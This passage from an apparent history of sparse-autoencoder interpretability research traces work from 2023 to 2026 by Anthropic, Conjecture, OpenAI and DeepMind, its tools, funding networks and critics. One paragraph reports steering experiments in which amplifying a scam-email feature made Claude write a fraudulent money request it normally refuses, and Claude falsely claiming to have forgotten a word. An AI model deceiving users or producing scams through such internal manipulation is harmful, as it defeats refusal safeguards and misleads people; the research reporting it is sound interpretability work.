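Alongside the paper, Anthropic published *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a post for a wider audience. In it, the company said that for the first time it felt the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science".

Results from a one-layer model could not establish that. Bricken and colleagues had chosen the model partly because it was easy to study. It probably had fewer features than a larger model, and because no later layers processed the result, they could work out almost directly how each latent affected the output. They acknowledged that this simplicity might make their findings less likely to hold in deeper models.

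They cited other researchers who had found interpretable latents in models with several layers, and mentioned preliminary results of their own. But in Cunningham and colleagues' experiments, the SAE's advantage shrank in the later layers of a six-layer model, and replacing one activation with its reconstruction noticeably worsened the model's performance. The published evidence suggested that SAEs could find some interpretable latents in deeper models, but it was too early to say that making SAEs larger was the main remaining task.

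The discussion in *Towards Monosemanticity* was more cautious than the public post. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they were to some extent "wandering in the dark" in recognising good features. They said the question they were least able to answer was how much of the model their latents explained. They were also unsure whether a feature always corresponds to one direction, and whether it makes sense to ask for the correct number of features. A larger SAE would not necessarily answer these scientific questions.

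Scaling up was also a real engineering problem. An SAE with 100 latents for each neuron, in a layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters. Bricken and colleagues thought training one might cost more than training the original model, much as Conjecture had warned ten months earlier. Trying the method on a larger model was also an obvious way to learn whether it generalised, so it was a reasonable next step for Anthropic. But calling the obstacle an engineering problem was a stronger claim, because it suggested that the basic method had already been shown to work. Bricken and colleagues also noted that large AI companies have significant expertise in such problems, which put companies like Anthropic in the best position to continue the work.

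### How independent the groups were

Three days after Anthropic's paper appeared, Robert Huben compared it with his own team's work in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*. The two teams had studied different parts of different models, using SAEs that differed in design. Huben believed both teams had been pleasantly surprised to find the other doing similar work, and he saw the overlap as a form of replication. A commenter called it a case of multiple discovery.

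The groups were in contact with each other. Trenton Bricken, the first-listed author of Anthropic's paper, had commented on Conjecture's report before its publication. Conjecture's researchers had also tested an idea from a 2022 paper by Bricken and others, who had found that training an autoencoder on noisy inputs produces sparse features. By June 2023, according to *Replication*, Bricken had reproduced Conjecture's result on artificial data. Anthropic's interest was already public, because its *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) had included a note by Bricken and colleagues entitled "Attacking Superposition with Dictionary Learning".

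Huben wrote that both teams had followed Conjecture's lead, though he did not know how directly Anthropic had. Bricken and colleagues emphasised a different link, describing the outside work as an independent investigation prompted by Anthropic's superposition paper. Both accounts fit the dates. Anthropic published the superposition hypothesis and suggested dictionary learning, Conjecture showed that a very simple version could work on artificial data, and the two teams then tried the method on language models.

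The agreement between these groups is good evidence that SAEs produce interpretable latents, but much weaker evidence that the latents are the model's own features. Cunningham's team, Anthropic and Nanda each trained SAEs on different models and found many latents that people could interpret, so this result was replicated early. But they all began with the assumption that models store features in superposition, and none of these experiments could easily have shown it to be false. If activations have some other structure, an SAE might still produce readable latents, and all three would have made the same mistake.

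This early period doesn't look much like a cascade. Conjecture's team could not have been copying Anthropic's success with SAEs, because Anthropic hadn't had any yet. Later researchers repeated the key experiment before building on it, and the disappointing results were public. Prestige may still have influenced which problem people chose, since superposition was an Anthropic research topic and the field was tiny. As late as April 2024, Anthropic (2024) estimated that mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions worldwide, and its own team had 17 people. By August of that year, Cunningham had co-written Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024).

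Sharkey later guessed that Conjecture's report had sped up progress by 0.1 to 4 months. If that is roughly right, somebody else would soon have tried SAEs anyway.

### Who received the credit

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic were generous to the other groups in their technical paper. They wrote that Sharkey's team deserved credit for concentrating on dictionary learning, and on SAEs in particular, while Anthropic was still exploring several approaches. They also described the work of Cunningham, Smith and Huben step by step and thanked all three for comments. They made one small mistake, describing Conjecture's six-layer model as having one layer.

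Much of this was missing from material for wider audiences. The public post mentioned only earlier efforts in neuroscience, machine learning and statistics. Anthropic said in *Unlocking AI understanding*, an undated leaflet for businesses, that its team had "pioneered" the use of dictionary learning to study AI models. That claim is hard to reconcile with the history in Anthropic's own paper, unless "pioneered" refers to the later work on large commercial models. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more accurate in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), where he called SAEs an existing technique whose usefulness Anthropic had discovered "in parallel with others".

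Anthropic's version quickly attracted attention outside the field. On 8 October 2023, Willison (2023) wrote in *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a short technology blog entry, that Anthropic appeared to have made a major breakthrough. The technology news site Slashdot carried the company's post the next day. Cunningham and colleagues' paper had a more conventional academic reception, with a presentation at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023 and an appearance at ICLR, another major conference, in 2024.

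Later citation totals are a poor way to compare the two papers' influence, because researchers often cite them together. The introduction to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), for example, lists Anthropic's superposition paper, Conjecture's report and both 2023 papers in a single citation. Prestige alone would not explain a difference in attention, either. Anthropic had used far more data, examined individual latents in more detail, and published an interactive website where anyone could look through the latents and judge them.

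## 2024: the large laboratories scale the method up

Anthropic had predicted that the next obstacle would be engineering, but by the end of 2023 researchers had published SAEs only for fairly small language models. Three of the best-known AI laboratories tested the prediction in 2024. Anthropic trained SAEs on a model it was selling to customers, OpenAI trained one on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind trained hundreds on models that anyone could download.

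### Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

In Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published on 21 May, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized commercial model. They chose the residual stream halfway through the model because activations there are smaller, training takes less compute, and they expected to find abstract concepts.

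For "Scaling Monosemanticity", Anthropic trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. To plan the largest, it first trained smaller SAEs with many combinations of dictionary size and training time. The lowest loss it could reach fell roughly as a power law, with each doubling of computing power cutting the loss by about the same proportion. Anthropic used that trend to decide how long to train the 34-million-latent dictionary.

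Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead latents made up about 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest. The largest dictionary had about 12 million working latents, only a little over four times as many as the middle one, although it was eight times the size.

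Some of these latents were much more abstract than those in Anthropic's one-layer model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Greek, and to pictures of it, although the SAEs were trained only on text. Another responded to mistakes in computer code. It was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, and on a division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence.

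The team then steered the model by holding single latents at chosen values. With the code-error latent at three times its highest observed value, Claude reported an error in correct code. At minus five times that value, it gave the output a faulty program would have produced without the bug. With a latent for scam emails at ten times its maximum, Claude wrote a message asking for $1 million, which it would normally have refused to do. In another test, Claude falsely claimed to have forgotten a word on request. When the team raised a latent for internal conflict, Claude produced the word and explained that it could not forget.

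Templeton and colleagues called the steering results compelling evidence that their interpretations match how the model uses its latents. The results show that the dictionary directions affect behaviour, but it is less clear that the unmodified model works the same way, because the team pushed latents far beyond any value they had observed. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route the model had not been using before.

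The team also measured how much the dictionaries missed. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the chance of finding a latent depended heavily on how often the word appeared in text. A dictionary with N working latents had roughly an even chance of containing a concept that appeared once in N tokens. By that rule, an even chance of finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion working latents, about 80 times as many as Anthropic had. The team thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that doing so in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model.

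The paper includes an early comparison with a simpler method. For a few concepts, the team computed a difference-of-averages direction from the handful of examples they had used to find a latent, and tested it as a probe and for steering. They couldn't interpret any of these directions from the text that activated them, and most failed to steer the model as intended. But researchers normally train probes on far more examples, and the team acknowledged that their result applied only when examples are scarce. They wrote that "it remains to be seen" whether the advantage matters in practice.

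In its public announcement, Anthropic called the work "the first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model". It was more careful about the remaining work than it had been in October 2023. It said that finding a full set of features with current techniques would be too expensive, and that it had yet to show that the safety-related features could make models safer.

### Golden Gate Claude

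Later that week Anthropic put a version of Claude online for 24 hours with the bridge latent turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, if a user asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it would write about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison, in a blog entry also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, described asking it for names for a pet pelican and getting "Golden Gate" as the first suggestion.

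The demonstration let people without technical training see that one latent had a strong and recognisable effect. Anthropic said that finding and altering such features made it more confident "that we're beginning to understand how large language models really work". The company stressed that nobody had told Claude to play a role or retrained it on text about bridges.

The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration did not show whether an SAE was necessary. Researchers could already steer models with directions computed from labelled examples, and examples about the bridge are easy to collect. Templeton and colleagues said they had not rigorously compared their latents with other steering methods. The bridge was also a poor test of the main argument for SAEs, which was that they might find concepts nobody had thought to look for.

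### OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues published their paper on 6 June, sixteen days after Anthropic's. Willison noted in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* that two of the paper's nine authors, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left OpenAI within the previous month.

In the notation used earlier, the encoder of their TopK design computes

z = TopK(W(x − b))

where TopK keeps only the k largest entries. Training then minimises only the reconstruction error, ||x − x̂||². A researcher can choose the number of active latents directly instead of trying values of λ until one gives the right number. Makhzani and Frey had proposed this kind of autoencoder in 2013.

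Gao and colleagues also reduced the share of dead latents, which reached 90% in some of their tests without countermeasures. They started each latent with the same direction in the encoder and decoder, and added a training objective that uses dead latents to reconstruct what the others miss. Only 7% of the latents were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. It had about half as many latents as Anthropic's largest dictionary, but more working ones.

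Reconstruction improved predictably with size. For GPT-4, the team fitted a formula for the error L of an SAE with n latents, of which k are active on each token:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

An error of 1 corresponds to always guessing the average activation. With k = 32, about 0.20 of the error doesn't depend on the dictionary size n, and the rest falls by about 11% each time n doubles. If the formula holds for dictionaries larger than those OpenAI trained, about a fifth of the variance would remain unexplained however many latents researchers added. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, plain noise. They also found that larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that the error fell more slowly for these models as the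 dictionaries grew.

Even so, with this SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledged this on the day of release, and also that many latents showed no clear pattern. OpenAI thought that fully mapping a leading model's concepts might take billions or trillions of latents.

Besides measuring reconstruction, Gao and colleagues checked how well the single best latent predicted the label in each of 61 classification tasks. Larger dictionaries generally did better, and latents predicted the labels better than individual numbers in the activation did. But that baseline is easy to beat. If superposition is right, a concept is spread across many numbers, so a linear probe would be a stronger baseline because it can use all of them at once.

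### Google DeepMind adopts the method

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had committed to SAEs before either of these papers appeared. In its first progress update (2024), part of which Templeton and colleagues cite, the team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. It said Anthropic's "excellent monthly updates" had inspired the update's format.

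DeepMind's researchers tested Anthropic's technical advice for themselves. They found that "ghost grads", Anthropic's proposed method for reducing the number of dead latents, worked less well than the older method of resetting them. They improved ghost grads until it was competitive, but still saw no compelling reason to switch. They also tried several training suggestions from Anthropic's February update and adopted only one setting. Their early attempts to build better steering directions out of SAE latents worked in some cases and failed in others.

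In August, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released their largest contribution, *Gemma Scope*, a free collection of trained SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. It covers three places in every layer of the models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, as well as three layers each of the 27-billion-parameter model and a 9-billion-parameter version trained to follow instructions.

The main release contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions that differ only in how sparse they are. Together the 400 have more than 30 million latents, though many probably overlap. Each SAE has between about 16,000 and 1 million latents. The team used more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and stored over 20 million gigabytes of activations.

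Lieberum and colleagues explained that the cost of training SAEs was limiting research outside industry. They called SAEs "an immature technique" and listed open problems for others to work on, including whether SAEs find a model's true concepts and whether they help with practical tasks, such as detecting attempts to get around a model's safeguards, compared with fair baselines. DeepMind was therefore spending heavily on a method before anyone had answered the basic questions about it. Since few outsiders could have trained such a collection, releasing one was also a sensible way to get those questions answered.

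### The contest over designs

Much of the technical work in 2024 went into better ways to decide which latents should be active. For example, an encoder might give four latents the values 3.0, 0.9, 0.4 and −1.0 before that decision.

- The standard design keeps every positive value, so three latents are active.
- The Gated design, which DeepMind's team introduced in April, decides which latents are active in one calculation and how strong they are in another.
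- TopK with k = 2 keeps 3.0 and 0.9. It keeps two latents for every token, however simple or complicated the text.
- BatchTopK sets the limit for a whole batch of tokens. With an average of two, one token might keep a single latent and another might keep three.
- JumpReLU, the design in Gemma Scope, learns a separate threshold for each latent. If all the thresholds were 0.5, it would keep 3.0 and 0.9 at full size.

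JumpReLU penalises the number of active latents instead of their total size, which avoids shrinkage. Because that number changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient for training, so DeepMind's team used an approximated one.

The designers mostly competed to reduce reconstruction error or damage to the model's predictions for a given number of active latents. Each group's design tended to do well in its own tests. Gao and colleagues found TopK the best overall, with Gated about equal on reconstruction error. Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU partly because their team's earlier work had shown that it performed slightly better than other designs. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK but had mixed results against JumpReLU.

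These improvements don't seem to have made latents easier to understand. DeepMind's team asked human raters to judge latents from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs, and separately tested how well a language model's descriptions predicted the latents' activity. Lieberum and colleagues report little discernible difference between the three designs on either measure. At Anthropic, Templeton and colleagues tried a different penalty that improved their usual measures but made the latents less interpretable, for reasons they didn't understand.

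The choice of settings can also matter a great deal. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test on artificial data with 128 true features, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. With a real language model, nobody can tell whether they have chosen a good k.

Improving reconstruction was still a reasonable aim, because an SAE can't help explain the part of an activation it leaves out. Reconstruction error is also easy to measure, and the result doesn't depend on who measures it. Reducing it gives researchers a clear result to publish, which may help explain why so many groups worked on it. Later comparisons with simpler methods tested whether better reconstruction made SAEs more useful.

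### What outsiders could check

Readers had very different means of checking the three laboratories' results.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemma 2 |
| Largest dictionary | 34 million latents | 16 million latents | 1 million latents |
| What outsiders got for that model | A website for browsing latents, and the steered Claude for a day | A website for browsing latents | Weights of the models and of the SAEs |
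| What they could run elsewhere | Their own version of the method | OpenAI's code and its SAEs for GPT-2 small | The same SAEs on any text they chose |

Readers could look through examples for latents from Claude and GPT-4 and judge whether a latent seemed to have a clear meaning. They couldn't test it on near misses, compare it with a linear probe, or repeat the training to see whether the same latents appeared again. Templeton and colleagues also left out the size of the model and the units on some plots, citing safety and competition, so outsiders couldn't compare the cost of the SAEs with that of the model.

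OpenAI's release was more useful, because anyone could test its method on GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. Those tests couldn't confirm the results for GPT-4. OpenAI had reported that larger models were harder to reconstruct and the latents it found in GPT-4 tended to be more complex. Gemma Scope let outsiders run almost any test on a fairly modern model, though one much less capable than the leading commercial systems.

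### Three pieces of evidence or one

Suppose a laboratory's verdict on a new method is right 70% of the time. Starting from even odds, one favourable verdict raises the odds that the method is good to 7 to 3. Three independent favourable verdicts raise them to about 13 to 1. If two of the laboratories copied the third, the odds would stay at 7 to 3.

The laboratories' results were close to independent evidence on whether researchers could train SAEs on large models and get many readable latents. Each laboratory trained on its own models, and any of them might have failed. OpenAI is very unlikely to have planned and trained a 16-million-latent SAE in the sixteen days after Anthropic's paper, and DeepMind had already announced its goals by then.

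The three results provide much less evidence about whether the latents are a model's own concepts. Like the teams of 2023, all three laboratories assumed superposition, so training larger dictionaries on larger models could not show that the assumption was wrong.

The laboratories' decision to work on SAEs at all was their least independent one. Templeton and colleagues wrote that the 2023 papers from Anthropic and from Cunningham's team had created significant excitement and a flurry of further work. The laboratories were also in close contact. Gao and colleagues followed an Anthropic procedure for studying how SAEs scale. They thanked Trenton Bricken of Anthropic for comments on their draft. They also thanked his colleagues Chris Olah, Adly Templeton and Hoagy Cunningham, and Neel Nanda of DeepMind, for discussions. Nanda had co-written an Anthropic paper in 2022.

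People in a cascade ignore their own evidence, but these researchers used theirs when deciding how to build an SAE. DeepMind rejected most of the training advice it tested. OpenAI replaced Anthropic's penalty and criticised the "loss recovered" score that both other laboratories had used. In June, Anthropic published its own comparison of the Gated and TopK designs with the standard one.

The laboratories gathered much less evidence on whether an SAE was the right tool. Anthropic trained linear probes, a simpler method, on only a handful of examples. OpenAI compared SAE latents with individual components of the activation vector, and DeepMind listed fair baselines as an open problem for others to solve. Linear probes take very little compute, so a lack of compute can't explain the delay in comparing them properly with SAEs.

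## How far the method spread outside the laboratories

People outside the laboratories had been publishing their own SAEs for months when Gemma Scope made hundreds of trained SAEs available to anyone online. The number of people who joined in is hard to estimate because no sound yearly count of SAE papers covers the whole period from 2022 to late 2026, and the partial counts use different rules.

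### Counting the papers

The best partial series comes from the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues. They searched Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, for work up to 12 October 2026. They found 199 records and kept 138 studies of SAEs after merging duplicates and checking that each study was in scope. The yearly figures below are sums across the topics in their table. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026), which analysed papers from five large AI conferences, is the source of the conference figures.

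| Year | SAE studies in the survey | Mechanistic interpretability papers at five conferences | All papers at those conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 13 | 12,121 |
| 2024 | 18 | 27 | 14,399 |
| 2025 | 53 | 100 | 19,800 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 66 | no figure | no figure |

The survey figures lag behind the research. Lamsiyah and colleagues date each study by the version they cite, so Cunningham's paper of September 2023 counts towards 2024, OpenAI's paper of June 2024 towards 2025, and the 2025 paper by Heap's team on random networks towards 2026. They also concentrated on conference papers and preprints from 2024 onwards, whereas much of the early SAE work appeared as forum posts. They warn that their table is not a growth curve. It shows that SAE studies were common by 2025, but not in which month the growth began or, by itself, how DeepMind's announcement affected it.

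The conference figures, by contrast, are well dated but indirect. Khanbayov and Kurban used software to pick key phrases from titles and authors' keywords, so an SAE paper counts only if "mechanistic interpretability" was among its phrases. By this measure, mechanistic interpretability as a whole grew from about 0.1% of conference papers in 2023 to 0.5% in 2025. The number of such papers rose almost eightfold, while the total number of conference papers grew by 63% and the number with "language model" among their key phrases roughly quadrupled.

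General growth in publishing explains only a small part of the rise up to 2025. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026) estimates that computer science papers on arXiv, the free archive where most AI research first appears, increased by 25.2% a year in 2023–2025, up from 9.5% a year in 2020–2022. Later figures need more caution because arXiv's monthly submissions in all subjects roughly doubled in the two years to September 2026.

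The share of interpretability research that involved SAEs depends almost entirely on what counts as interpretability. A keyword search in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found 3 publications on mechanistic interpretability in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 23 in 2024. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) assembled 13,000 studies of how AI models work. There are 138 SAE studies, which is about 1% of that number but almost as many as the 140 conference papers in the table. Neither comparison gives a real share, because the collections cover different years and kinds of publication.

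Sudden surges are also fairly normal in AI research. Of the 223 topics that had at least ten papers in 2022, Khanbayov and Kurban found that 30 at least tripled in one of the next three years. Among the ten fast-growing topics they list, mechanistic interpretability grew ninth-fastest between 2024 and 2025, behind topics such as video generation and AI agents. So the surge doesn't show that interpretability is unusually prone to fashion, although researchers on the other nine topics may have been copying each other too.

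In 61 of the survey's 138 studies, the main subject was either the design of SAEs or ways of studying their latents. Other researchers applied SAEs to new areas, including Italian language models, document retrieval and speech recognition. One study in 2025 and 11 in 2026 dealt with speech or mixed media. Applications had started before 2025. LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, has a list of posts titled *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* that includes one from October 2024 about using SAEs to write radiology reports.

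### What made joining cheap

Most of the basic tools appeared within a few months in early 2024. In February, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) released twelve SAEs with about 25,000 latents each. GPT-2 small was already the standard test model for interpretability researchers. Bloom also published the training code and a tutorial, and suggested starter projects, such as finding latents that are often active together or cases where the usual displays of a latent mislead people.

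Bloom's post is unusually clear about costs. Training an SAE with 50,000 latents on a billion tokens had taken about 20 hours and perhaps $10 of computing on one graphics card. A week later, training one with 25,000 latents on 300 million tokens took three hours, or about $1.50 at the same rate. Bloom gave much of the credit to Anthropic's "ghost grads" technique. Within a day a reader found a bug in the code, and Bloom concluded that the technique had not been working as intended. The SAEs were still quite good, and the smaller dictionary alone could explain why so few latents were dead. Bloom had credited a respected laboratory's technique with an improvement that probably came from elsewhere, but publishing the code had let a reader catch the mistake.

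Bloom's code grew into *SAELens* (Bloom, Tigges and colleagues, 2024), a library that other people could use for their own models. Its browser-based tutorials cover loading a trained SAE, examining its latents and training a new one. In March, Callum McDougall announced SAE-Vis, which reproduced the "dashboards" Anthropic had used to show what text activates a latent. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released a smaller library based on OpenAI's TopK recipe. It computes activations during training instead of storing them, which saves a lot of disk space but makes it slower to try several settings on the same data.

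The website Neuronpedia let people explore SAEs without writing code. It began as a game in which players wrote more than 10,000 descriptions of neurons. In early 2024 its developers dropped the game to build tools for researchers, and by March, when *Announcing Neuronpedia* was published, the site had more than 600,000 SAE dashboards. Visitors could type in their own text to check whether a latent responded as described. They could also search descriptions written by a language model, which the developers called "not currently amazing".

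Larger collections followed. Google DeepMind (2024) announced Gemma Scope on 31 July with a demonstration on Neuronpedia. Later that year, Zhengfu He and colleagues released Llama Scope, a collection of SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Both collections covered far more capable models than GPT-2 small, and users did not have to train anything themselves.

In late 2023, a student with one graphics card could already do research by repeating Cunningham's quick experiments on very small models or starting from Nanda's tutorial and SAEs. But to study any other model, the student had to adapt the training code, find a suitable sparsity penalty, deal with dead latents and build a way to inspect the remaining ones. Even then, a disappointing result might mean only that the student had trained the SAE badly.

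By late 2024 the same student could begin with the research question. To study how a model represents legal language, for example, they could search Neuronpedia for likely latents, test them on new text, and download the SAE to measure how changing them affects the model. An SAE for Gemma-2-2B with 16,000 latents has about 74 million weights (2 × 16,000 × 2,304), which take up 0.3 gigabytes at four bytes each. The model takes up about 5 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so both fit on a good gaming graphics card.

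Training a collection of sparse autoencoders like Gemma Scope was expensive. Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who works on rival methods, estimated the cost of repeating Gemma Scope in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), an annotated song lyric about the disputes in the field. Potts started from a fifth of GPT-3's training compute and arrived at about 175,000 hours on one modern AI chip, or $210,000–350,000 at rental prices. A student with one such chip would need 20 years. The estimate leaves out the cost of running the Gemma models and storing their activations.

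Free SAEs made research much cheaper, but they also led many people to study the same few dictionaries. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* lists five releases for that model between February and July 2024, including OpenAI's and two of Bloom's. Researchers kept using them long after the model was obsolete. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026), Zhang and Wang tested hundreds of SAEs, including Bloom's and newer ones they had trained themselves. If a popular dictionary has a flaw, ten papers that rely on it may all repeat the same error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

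As in Fujimura's study of cancer research, such tools can attract researchers whether or not the theory behind them is right.

### People and money

Bloom did the GPT-2 work at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. Each cohort spends 12 weeks in Berkeley, and some participants continue in London for another six to twelve months. Bloom's mentors were Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind. Manifund and Lightspeed Grants, which both fund AI safety projects, funded the work.

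Neuronpedia relied on the same small network. Its founder, Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, worked on it full-time, and Bloom helped direct it. The project got its first donations through Manifund and then a year of funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, which also supports AI safety work. The announcement included advice for people who wanted to learn about SAEs to apply to MATS or to ARENA, a training programme. A newcomer could learn the method from researchers who used it, practise on tools built by those researchers' former students, and apply to funders who had already paid for similar work.

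The field had perhaps 50 full-time positions worldwide, so even a small network of this kind could change its direction. A few mentors with several students each could account for a noticeable share of its output. Nanda co-wrote at least five of the works that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, including the papers that introduced the Gated, JumpReLU and BatchTopK designs. The BatchTopK paper appeared at a NeurIPS conference workshop in 2024. BlackboxNLP, a yearly workshop on analysing language models, also accepted SAE papers in 2024 and 2025, which gave newcomers somewhere to present modest results.

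Commercial interest began in September 2024 with the start-up Goodfire. Its first research preview, which it later withdrew, was a chat interface for Meta's Llama-3-8B with an SAE attached. Users could see which latents had contributed to a reply and turn them up or down. McGrath (2024), in *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, explained that Goodfire had trained the SAE on a large collection of chatbot conversations because ordinary web text produced latents that worked less well in chat. This may be because web text lacks the special markers that separate turns in a conversation, and some of the latents that most affect a chatbot's behaviour are active on those markers.

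Goodfire chose to follow Anthropic, largely using the settings in its April 2024 update, although newer designs had better scores. McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, gave a technical reason for this, a worry that TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries contained latents that were active too often. Investigating this would have delayed the release, but McGrath said that the company still needed to understand the alternatives.

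### What researchers said at the time

Published arguments for SAEs in 2024 were mostly about what they might make possible. Bloom wrote that they "represent a major scientific breakthrough" and compared them to DNA sequencing, which does not cure a disease but is necessary for inventing some treatments. Bloom also liked that SAEs need no labels, because they might then work even if researchers have the wrong idea of how models think. But Bloom warned in the same post that language models got worse when researchers replaced their activations with SAE reconstructions. A biologist would similarly doubt a sequencer if the sequenced DNA no longer worked when put back into a bacterium.

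The developers of Neuronpedia called themselves "cautiously optimistic". They wrote in their announcement, "If SAEs suck, then our work will hopefully help us work that out". A reader asked how they would know if SAEs were finding patterns in the text instead of the model. The reply cited Anthropic's test on a model with random weights, but acknowledged that a model may itself learn the patterns in its text, and that it was unclear what result would separate the two possibilities. Heap's team later tested this doubt in an experiment, but the exchange shows that people in the field were aware of it before most of the SAE papers in the survey appeared.

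McGrath called SAEs the most successful method of their kind so far, but described superposition, the idea behind them, as "still largely an intuition" with little evidence outside toy models. When Goodfire adjusted latents, some reliably changed the model's behaviour, while others that looked very similar had almost no effect.

None of these authors justified the choice by saying that SAEs had beaten a simpler method at a practical job. They said fairly openly that they were betting on a promising tool. One reason in the Neuronpedia announcement does concern what other people were doing. Its developers thought it a safe bet that there would soon be many SAEs to host, with "many different labs training SAEs". This was a good reason for them, since a shared website becomes more useful as more people join. Such direct benefits from conformity can also keep people using a method after they begin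 to doubt it.

At least one prominent researcher objected while the method was still spreading. On 5 August 2024, a few days after the release of Gemma Scope, Potts wrote on Twitter, "The rapid convergence around SAEs seems premature to me". Potts added that SAEs had no record of practical success that would justify neglecting other options. The objection matters more than criticism from 2026 because Potts could not yet know how the comparisons would turn out.

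Potts gave a more dramatic account in 2026, dating the period in which people treated interpretability and SAEs as the same thing from about 23 May 2024, when Golden Gate Claude appeared, to 26 March 2025. Potts recalled that junior researchers seemed baffled to hear that other methods existed. Potts considers the rush to SAEs irrational and blames it on Golden Gate Claude. Potts has a stake in the argument, having helped to develop a competing method and a benchmark on which SAEs did badly.

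*The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, by agarriga, also gives much of the credit to Nanda's charisma and the number of young people Nanda was mentoring, and mentions Golden Gate Claude. In it, agarriga admits to not following the excitement in 2024 and gets some of the history wrong, for example by saying that two teams invented SAEs in 2023. The claim about mentoring is still plausible, because Bloom's post and Nanda's many joint papers support it independently.

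The movement was already under way when Golden Gate Claude was released. Bloom's SAEs, SAE-Vis and the new Neuronpedia all appeared at least seven weeks earlier, and funders had already paid for some of this work. The demonstration may well have brought in many more people, but yearly paper counts are too coarse to separate its effect from that of Gemma Scope, which came out ten weeks later.

### Researchers who stayed with other methods

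SAEs did not replace every other method, even at the height of the excitement. Potts and others continued to work on causal abstraction, which tests whether a model follows a proposed series of steps. Suppose a model correctly answers 2 × (3 + 5) = 16, and a researcher thinks that a certain activation holds the sum in brackets. The researcher runs the model on 3 × (2 + 1) and copies the activation from that run into the original calculation. If the activation holds the sum, the model should now compute 2 × 3 and answer 6.

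Often a quantity occupies only part of an activation. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore learns which directions to copy. If b is the activation in the original run and s the one from the other run, it replaces b with

b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

where the rows of R are the learned directions. With one direction, R = (0.6, 0.8), and activations b = (5, 0) and s = (0, 10), the overlaps with R are 3 for b and 8 for s. The method adds the missing 5 units along R and gets (8, 4), leaving the part of b at right angles to R unchanged. Like an SAE, this method looks for meaningful directions, but the researcher has to propose a quantity first and know what the model should answer after each swap. Potts describes new work on the method in 2024, 2025 and 2026, along with continuing arguments about whether it can find patterns the model never uses.

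Circuit analysis, which traces how parts of a model work together, also continued, though some of its practitioners adopted SAEs. Circuits and reasoning were the main subject of 20 of the 138 studies in the survey. Other researchers still studied the model's own parts. Wang and colleagues built a system of AI agents to run interpretability experiments and used it to examine attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Without using an SAE, they found that switching off one head in a small model cut the model's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.34 at reporting what another person believes, but hardly changed its general ability to predict text.

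Researchers also kept using linear probes, partly because they take so little compute. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues used them as the standard for judging SAEs. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) listed circuit analysis, SAEs, transcoders and steering separately among the methods it would cover.

The most telling departure was that of Lee Sharkey, who had led Conjecture's first SAE experiments. According to agarriga, Sharkey's group gave up on SAEs because of theoretical doubts about how models represent concepts. It moved to parameter decomposition, which breaks up a model's weights instead of its activations, hoping to find the separate operations the model has learned. Agarriga lists this among the doubts that built up before DeepMind's announcement. If that is right, some of the earliest users followed their own judgement while newcomers were still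 arriving.

"Field-wide" is therefore too strong if it means that everyone used SAEs. The term fits what researchers discussed better than what they worked on. SAEs got most of the attention and were probably the easiest way into the field, so a student could spend a year in it and encounter little else.

### Prestige, tools or results

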